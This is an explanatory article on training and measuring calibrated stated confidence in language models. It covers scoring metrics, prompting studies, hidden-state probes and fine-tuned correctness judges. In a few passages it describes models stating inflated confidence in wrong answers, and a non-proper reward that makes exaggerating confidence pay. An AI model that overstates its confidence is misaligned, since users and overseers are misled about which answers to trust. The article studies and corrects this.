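# Training language models to state calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning and hidden-state classifiers

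## What stated confidence is and how to measure its quality

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It can answer almost any question this way, but its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to have the model state how likely its answer is to be correct, either as a number ("Canberra, 90%") or in words ("Canberra, almost certainly"). Researchers call this verbalised confidence, a term that goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach such estimates to its answers to arithmetic questions.

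If a model's stated confidence is trustworthy, software can accept answers above some confidence threshold and send the rest to a person or a more expensive model, and readers can tell which claims to check. Developers seldom publish evidence on whether stated confidence is trustworthy, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to measure its quality. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

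### Three sources of a confidence score

Verbalised confidence has two alternatives. The older one uses the model's own token probabilities. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer is the probability of that exact string. This works fairly well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported good calibration there for larger models. In free-form answers, the string's probability reflects the wording as much as the claim. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* with a multiple-choice test that gains an extra option, a synonym of an existing one. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each looks half as likely as before, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A false sentence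 can also get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*.

The other alternative to stated confidence is agreement among repeated samples. One asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures the share of samples that match the given answer. Five samples allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and take five times as much compute as one. Free-form answers also require a second model to identify which of them mean the same thing. If the model repeats the same misconception in every sample, the agreement is 1 even though the answer is wrong.

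Verbalised confidence takes a few extra tokens, works through any text interface and applies to the claim however it is worded. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and ordinary training does little to ensure that answers given with "95%" confidence are right 95% of the time. For example, on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the instruction-tuned models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) stated confidences 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

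### Ten answers, three measures

The quality of stated confidence depends on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Weather forecasters separated the two long ago. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

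Three measures are standard. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean of $(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

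Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here is how three ways of stating confidence score:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on the six correct, 0.5 on the four wrong | 0.26 | 1 | 0.106 |
| 0.95 on all ten | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.363 |

In the first row, all ten answers are in one bin with confidence and accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. In the second row, the six answers at 0.9 are all correct, a gap of 0.1, and the four at 0.5 are all incorrect, a gap of 0.5, so the ECE is (6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.26. All 24 correct–incorrect pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.5²)/10 = 0.106.

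The second model is more useful for nearly any practical purpose, even though its ECE is poor and the first model's is perfect, because a threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 removes every error. Its confidence is also easy to correct, since one can use some graded answers to learn to read 0.9 as 1 and 0.5 as 0. Relabelling can't help the first model rank its answers, because it gives them all the same confidence.

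Both patterns occur in practice. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra state its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis before it tried. The mean stated chance was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes. The AUROC estimate is rough because there were only nine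 successes, and the model was forecasting an attempt rather than judging a finished answer. Still, a mathematician could sensibly use such numbers to choose which conjectures to try first, but would be badly misled by treating them as the actual chances of success.

The Brier score is the best single measure of the three because it responds to both properties, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.106 of the perfect ranker in the table. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and AUROC can look respectable even when all of the ranking comes from a few unusual answers. A useful evaluation therefore reports all three alongside accuracy and a count of how often the model used each confidence value.

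### What models state without special training

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether models need training to state calibrated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the favoured answer, which makes the token probabilities less calibrated. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number often gave better calibration. On trivia questions, this reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024. On science questions, it reduced ChatGPT's ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

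The result has two limitations. Many commercial models did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers. For those models, they were in effect comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. The gains were also less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model. On trivia, its calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.151 to 0.071, but its confidence scores ordered the answers less well. A measure of accuracy when only the most confident answers are kept fell from 0.865 to 0.793.

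Xiong and colleagues tested five models, mostly on reasoning tasks, and found less encouraging results. The models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do. GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of 0.627, and the other four models scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Better prompts lowered the ECE but did little to improve AUROC. Using agreement among five sampled answers helped more. For GPT-3.5, it raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law questions. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Tian and colleagues' strongest results concern calibration, much of it on factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues' weakest concern discrimination. A prompt can bring average confidence close to the model's actual accuracy without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones.

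Later evidence on small open models is discouraging. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, close to the third row of the table above. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the few answers with confidence below the ceiling accounted for all of the discrimination. A ten-step scale in words did not solve the problem, because that prompt cut accuracy below 5% in five of the seven models. Cacioli used one bare prompt and always took the most likely token, so richer prompts may do better.

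Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same crowding in three newer open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even for wrong answers. The form of the question also affects stated confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when asked to give its confidence as a number and in 14% when asked to give it in words.

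The largest commercial models vary in how well they state confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 four-option questions, some deliberately unknowable. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence range and had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

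A model's calibration can also vary widely between tasks, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, and its Ultra version was the model that missed by 51 points on the conjectures. Some models are slightly underconfident. On an author-identification task in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stated 14.9% on average and was right 16.9% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% and was right 5% of the time.

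Models that reason at length before answering are somewhat better calibrated, though how much better is disputed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they beat comparable non-reasoning models on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that they are typically overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning makes this worse. Both findings can be true, since a model can be better calibrated than another and still be overconfident.

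Prompting probably will not close the gap. A model first learns how to express confidence from human writing, and Kapoor and colleagues note that most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Even if a model copied the confidence of a well-calibrated person, it would be miscalibrated, because models and people fail at different things. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse at multiplication.

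Later stages of training can make calibration worse. Correctness-only reinforcement learning (RLVR), the standard way to train reasoning models, rewards an answer if a checker accepts it, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and "I don't know" gets nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reached 63% accuracy, and its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would have scored by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

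The case for training is therefore strong for small and open models, but weaker, or at least dependent on the task, for the best commercial ones. In Cacioli's data, the difficulty of a question still correlated with the models' average stated confidence at 0.50, even though the stated values clustered near the top of the scale. This suggests that training can draw on some existing information about likely errors, little of which is reflected in stated confidence.

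### The tools of training

That information may be in the model's hidden states, the long vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token position as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors as input and predicts, for example, whether the answer is correct, without changing the language model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the model's weights (its learned numbers) so that the desired output becomes more probable. Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

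Supervised fine-tuning requires examples of the text the model should produce, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output. The model generates several outputs, a program assigns each a reward, and an update makes the outputs with higher rewards more probable and the others less probable. The model can learn only from outputs it happens to produce, which is one reason why it can still state a narrow range of confidence values after training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler, related method that takes pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second, without a separate model to compute rewards.

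A reward for confidence needs some care, because an obvious choice can teach exaggeration. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.7 and the penalty is the plain distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average. Stating 1 costs 0.30, so the dishonest number wins. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes the temptation. If the true probability is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

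$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for an incorrect one, so the penalty for a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large.

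Some trained approaches fit a probe to the model's hidden states and read the confidence from it. Kapoor and colleagues also fine-tune the model with LoRA so that it judges its answers better. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a second model as a listener that accepts or rejects each answer, and forms preference pairs from the outcomes. Rewarding Doubt and RLCR apply reinforcement learning to the stated number. Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence, while RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, rewards the answer and the confidence together. Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on target confidences in 2022, and it is now used again, both as an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute and as preparation for it.

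Measuring the quality of stated confidence requires answers that the model itself produced, each labelled correct or incorrect. A program can grade arithmetic answers. For free-form questions, another language model usually grades the answers by comparing them with a reference, and its mistakes become errors in the labels used to learn the confidence.

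## Training a classifier on the model's hidden states

A few thousand graded answers are enough to train a probe to predict the probability that an answer is correct. This probability serves as the confidence score.

### The procedure

The model first answers a set of questions like those it will face in use. The studies below trained on between about 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A program or a second model then grades the answers. Careless grading adds noise, and a probe can also learn the grader's systematic errors. If a string-matching program tends to accept long answers, for instance, a probe that detects length will seem to detect correctness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that rough grading rules create false signals, which can persist even when the probe is tested on different data.

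The next step is to run each question and answer through the model and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, this is typically a vector of 4,096 numbers. The most informative layer is usually in the middle or somewhat later, but it differs between models, so it's worth comparing several on validation data. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested all 36 layers of a forecasting model and found the best discrimination in layers 19 to 24.

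The meaning of the classifier's score depends on which token the hidden state comes from. With a hidden state from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, the classifier can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question right. With one from the end of the answer, it can also take the particular answer into account. The early score can be used to send hard questions elsewhere before the model uses compute to answer them. On the forecasting model, probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also predicted correctness from the question alone, although their probes generalised poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning.

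The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ graded answers, where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if not:

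$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i \log \hat p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big]$$

This is the logarithmic score from the previous section, averaged over the answers, so it favours honest probabilities. With thousands of weights and only thousands of examples, the probe can memorise its training data, but a penalty on large weights reduces that risk. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network often helps little. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found at most marginal improvements with ordinary decoding. The exception was a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, where a network raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 on one measure of success.

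A probe trained with a proper loss can still be miscalibrated on new answers. The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out graded answers so that $\sigma(as+b)$, where $s$ is the probe's score, matches how often the answers are right. Platt scaling can't improve the ranking, because a positive $a$ leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, applied this method to the token probabilities of GPT-3.5's answers about short passages. The ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.03, while the AUROC stayed at 0.70.

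### Early classifiers and their limits

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether hidden states carry information about truth. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and a false version with 34 in place of 1. They ran each statement through two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a network with three small layers to classify the statement as true or false from the hidden state at its last word. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on facts from the training topics.

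The classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT at layer 20 of 32 and 83% for Llama 2 at layer 16, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%. The same classifier also scored 54% on vectors from BERT, a smaller text model, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal the answers. The classifier also avoided some faults of token probabilities. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a string probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

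The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, about half of them true. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it accepted too many sentences as true, and the best layer reached only 64% accuracy, although its AUROC was 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.88 for the best layer and raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The classifier's ranking of sentences carried over to the model's own writing better than its probabilities did, so the data used to rescale the probabilities should be the model's own answers. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a less favourable follow-up, which concluded that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, tracked truth within its training distribution but not beyond it.

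A year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a model to predict the probability that it would answer a given question correctly, which is closer to confidence. An extra output layer at the last token of the question produced this prediction, called P(IK) for "I know". The model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so minimizing cross-entropy moved the prediction towards two thirds. Training adjusted the whole language model as well as the extra layer, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. The next section covers how much adjusting the model improves on keeping it frozen.

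The largest model had 52 billion parameters. Its results show how much the training questions matter:

| Test questions | AUROC / Brier, trained on trivia only | AUROC / Brier, trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
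| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the classifier ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after broader training. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything and did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 would have. Discrimination transferred unevenly and calibration barely transferred, so such a classifier will probably need to be rescaled for new kinds of questions and may need to be retrained.

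One result suggests that the classifier picks up more than a question's topic. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame. It rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, although training had never included source material.

### From a number to a confident or doubtful reply

Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state its P(IK) as a percentage in text, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the extra output layer. A probe's output is separate from the text, so a reply can include the word "definitely" while the probe gives 30%. Software can print the probe's number beside the answer, but getting the model to express it in the reply takes a further step, which reinforcement learning on the stated confidence avoids.

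Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, built that step for BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook. The chatbot answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly, yet sounded confident in 29% of its replies. Their system works as follows:

1. BlenderBot answers the question.
2. A classifier, trained on 50,000 graded replies, takes the hidden states for the question and the reply and outputs the probability that the reply is correct.
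3. A threshold converts the probability into a control token, a special word in the input that stands for a level of confidence: ignorance, some doubt or high confidence.
4. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot receives the question, the first reply and the control token, and rewrites the reply in the requested tone.

The rewriting model was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from 25,000 questions, each with a token for how confident BlenderBot's original reply had sounded. This taught it to control its tone, but changing the tone often changed the answer too. When it had to sound confident, only 57% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. The second stage added the original reply to the input, with another token for whether to keep its content, and this raised the figure to 88%. Human judges confirmed that the tone matched the token in at least 96% of cases.

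With the full system, the share of confident replies that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because the system sounded confident much less often. On 3,793 test questions, confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, and those that were also correct fell from about 145 to 28. Total accuracy barely changed, so most of the correct answers were now expressed with doubt. Mielke and colleagues had chosen the threshold, 0.375, to make confident replies as reliable as possible, and with the settings their search selected, the system never used the token for ignorance. A lower threshold would have kept more of the correct answers confident but also produced more confident errors.

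The classifier's own ECE was 0.018, but a constant prediction of 5% would also have an ECE near zero, because the chatbot is right about 5% of the time. The lasting contribution is the control mechanism, which would work with any better predictor. However, its scale is coarse, so a listener can't tell from a confident tone whether the estimated probability of being right was 40% or 95%.

### Predicting confidence from text alone

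Many commercial models don't expose their hidden states. Ulmer and colleagues designed APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets) for such models. A separate small language model, DeBERTaV3, takes the text of the question and answer and predicts how likely the answer is to be correct.

APRICOT also groups questions with similar meanings and uses the large model's accuracy within each group as the training target, instead of labelling each answer 1 or 0. If the model gets three out of four questions about capital cities right, all four examples have a target of 0.75. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and target.

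With about 12,000 training questions per dataset, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.09 on trivia answers from Vicuna 7B, an open chat model. The percentages that Vicuna stated when asked had an AUROC of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.38. Token probabilities, where available, had an AUROC of 0.79, so APRICOT's gain over them was much smaller. On GPT-3.5's trivia answers, APRICOT had a higher AUROC than the stated percentages (0.72 against 0.63) but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06 against 0.01. APRICOT needs no extra samples from the large model, and its auxiliary model adds little computation per answer. Like a probe, it outputs a number, which a separate step must put into words.

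### Probes of 2025 and 2026

Newer probes use more than a single stored hidden state. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2025) introduces CCPS, a method that measures how easily a small disturbance to the hidden states would change the answer. For each token of the answer, CCPS takes the final hidden state and finds the direction in which that token's probability falls fastest. It pushes the state in this direction in five steps and records features of how the model's output probabilities change, including the size of the push needed to make a different token the most probable. A small classifier then predicts from these features whether the answer is correct.

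CCPS was trained on a mix of question sets and tested on four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE was between 0.042 and 0.046 and its AUROC between 0.68 and 0.78. On free-form exam answers, its AUROC was lower, from 0.66 to 0.71, and the fine-tuning method of Kapoor and colleagues ranked answers better on two of the four models. On average, CCPS cut ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points relative to the strongest earlier method. These margins may slightly overstate its advantage, because the fine-tuning method scored close to guessing on MMLU-Pro and may not have trained well. CCPS requires full access to the model's internals and a gradient calculation for every token of the answer, and it may need new settings for each model.

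*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) examines how the hidden state forms. Each layer of a language model contains a sub-network that adds a vector to a running total. The paper describes the path of that total with eleven geometric features per layer, such as the relative size of each addition, whether it reinforces or opposes the total so far, and how directly the path leads to its end point. A linear probe combines these features with the probability of the chosen option, so an abrupt turn can count as a stronger sign of error when the model is otherwise confident.

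Their test covered nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice tasks. The metric was the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over confidence thresholds. The probe beat the option's probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, and the gain was largest where that probability was least informative. On general exam questions, the average error fell from 50.5% to 28.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 11.1% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5 14B. The eleven features matched or beat a classifier on the full hidden states in 24 combinations, but did much worse on some summarisation tests.

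These results concern ranking, despite the word "calibrated" in the title. The training loss gave errors and correct answers equal total weight, which distorts the probabilities when one is rarer, so users must rescale the output to get a usable percentage. The probe also needs separate training for each model and task. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training, the probe beat the option's probability in only some combinations. The probe adds negligible computation per answer.

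When a model reasons at length, a probe can update its estimate of success as the solution proceeds. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a small transformer to predict, after each reasoning step, whether the final answer would be correct. It uses the hidden states from successive steps and needs no extra samples. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that how a probe combines hidden states across tokens can matter more for calibration than for discrimination. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most were persistently overconfident. Probes that summarised how the entries of the hidden state vary together ranked forecasts equally well and were much better calibrated.

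### Knowledge or difficulty?

A probe could score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Some questions are hard for every model, and a classifier that identifies them will rank answers fairly well. Mielke and colleagues found signs of this. A BERT classifier that used the words but not BlenderBot's hidden states had an average log loss of 0.164, compared with 0.165 for the full classifier. The version of APRICOT trained on group targets offers even stronger evidence. These targets are the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so they carry information only about kinds of question. Yet this version matched or beat the AUROC of a version trained on individual grades in all four of Ulmer and colleagues' tests.

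The text of an answer can also help predict whether it is correct. In ordinary text generation, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that predictors trained on the answer records of several models perform about as well as probes made for one model, which would suggest that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness.

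Some evidence suggests that these classifiers measure more than the general difficulty of a question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's average P(IK), the predicted probability that it knows the answer, was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those only the other model got right. The gap is small, but it would not exist if P(IK) measured only general difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They still helped to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't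 do.

A probe may also detect the model's opinion of its answer, which is usually but not always correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that a model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. Probes trained on correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. A probe that follows the model's opinion will give high confidence to misconceptions, which are the errors that people would most like a confidence score to catch.

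An estimate of difficulty is enough to decide which questions to send to a stronger model, and a text-only classifier may provide it with less compute. But to choose between two answers to the same question, or to catch an error on an easy question, the score has to depend on the answer itself. A developer can check whether it does by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline and measuring AUROC on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

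## Fine-tuning a model to judge answers: Kapoor et al.

A probe on a frozen model can use only what the model already computes, while fine-tuning can change the hidden states so that they carry more information about errors. Kapoor and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning helps on open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also tested whether the judge must be a copy of the model that wrote the answers, a question several later papers have studied.

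### Three designs for the judge

All three designs take a question and a finished answer as input and output the probability that the answer is correct.

- Probe: a small neural network takes the hidden state at the last layer as input, and the language model stays frozen.
- LoRA: the small network is the same, but training also adjusts low-rank adapters inside the language model, so the hidden states can change.
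- LoRA + Prompt: the input ends with a question asking whether the answer is correct, with the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training adjusts the adapters so that the model puts more probability on the right option. There is no extra network.

With LoRA + Prompt, the confidence is the share of the probability that falls on "ii":

$$\hat p = \frac{P(\text{ii})}{P(\text{i}) + P(\text{ii})}$$

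If the model gives "ii" a probability of 0.6 and "i" a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A similar question also works without training, and Kapoor and colleagues used this untrained judge as one of their baselines.

In their slides, Kapoor and colleagues describe all three designs as versions of a classifier. The judge is a separately tuned copy of the answering model, so its confidence score, like a probe's, is not part of the reply. Lists of verbalised-confidence methods often include this work, probably because the judge is a language model that responds to a question.

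### Training and rescaling

The training questions came from 16 public benchmarks, including school science, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and mathematical word problems. Each model answered them by always taking the most likely next token. Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graded answers and held out 2,000 for rescaling. They repeated this for LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and for the chat version of each.

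To save time and money, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade the open-ended answers. On five exam subjects, its estimates of model accuracy differed from human graders' by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for simple string matching and 4.5 for GPT-4. In anatomy and mathematics, the difference was 14.8 points. Correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct cancel out in these estimates, so the share of wrong labels may be higher than the differences above.

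Fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels can pull the model far from its original behaviour. To limit this, the training loss includes a penalty for drift. Let $p$ be the base model's probabilities for the tokens of the target answer, $q$ the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens, and $m$ the average of the two. The loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{judge}} + \kappa \cdot \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{m_t}$$

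Here $L_{\text{judge}}$ is the cross-entropy on the correctness labels, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Half the expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities to each token and grows as those probabilities become more different.

The penalty reduced the average ECE across the six models from 29.9% to 10.8%. The AUROC hardly changed, rising from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the judge ranked answers about equally well either way. Overfitting may explain the difference in ECE. Training ran for 10,000 updates of 32 examples each, which repeated each example about 16 times, and so much repetition tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. The paper is inconsistent about which penalty it used, so the released code is worth checking before trying to reproduce the result. The results table labels the penalty KL, while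 the appendix describes the Jensen–Shannon version and reports that KL in either direction did not work well enough.

The last step, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the two options by a single number $T$, fitted on the held-out answers, before converting them to probabilities. This is Platt scaling with the constant $b$ fixed at zero. If the score for "ii" is 2 higher than the score for "i", the confidence is 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 therefore moves an overconfident judge's probabilities closer to 0.5.

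### Results on exam questions

The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which was not among the 16 training benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also made an open-ended version by removing the options, so the model had to write its own answer, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

On the multiple-choice questions, even the frozen probe beat the baselines, which included the probability of the chosen option and a percentage stated by the model. On the open-ended questions, good performance required both the adapters and the prompt. Another baseline, agreement among ten sampled answers, was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. The stated percentages ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained designs did, but were poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

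Using a larger model did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning. On the open-ended questions, more accurate models were no better calibrated when prompted, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. The prompted models included some from the newer LLaMA-3 family, but the best of them still ranked its answers much worse than LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest fine-tuned model.

The comparison probably understates how well frozen probes can perform, because the probe used only the last layer, which is usually not the most informative one. Fine-tuning beat this probe, but a probe on a well-chosen layer might close part of the gap.

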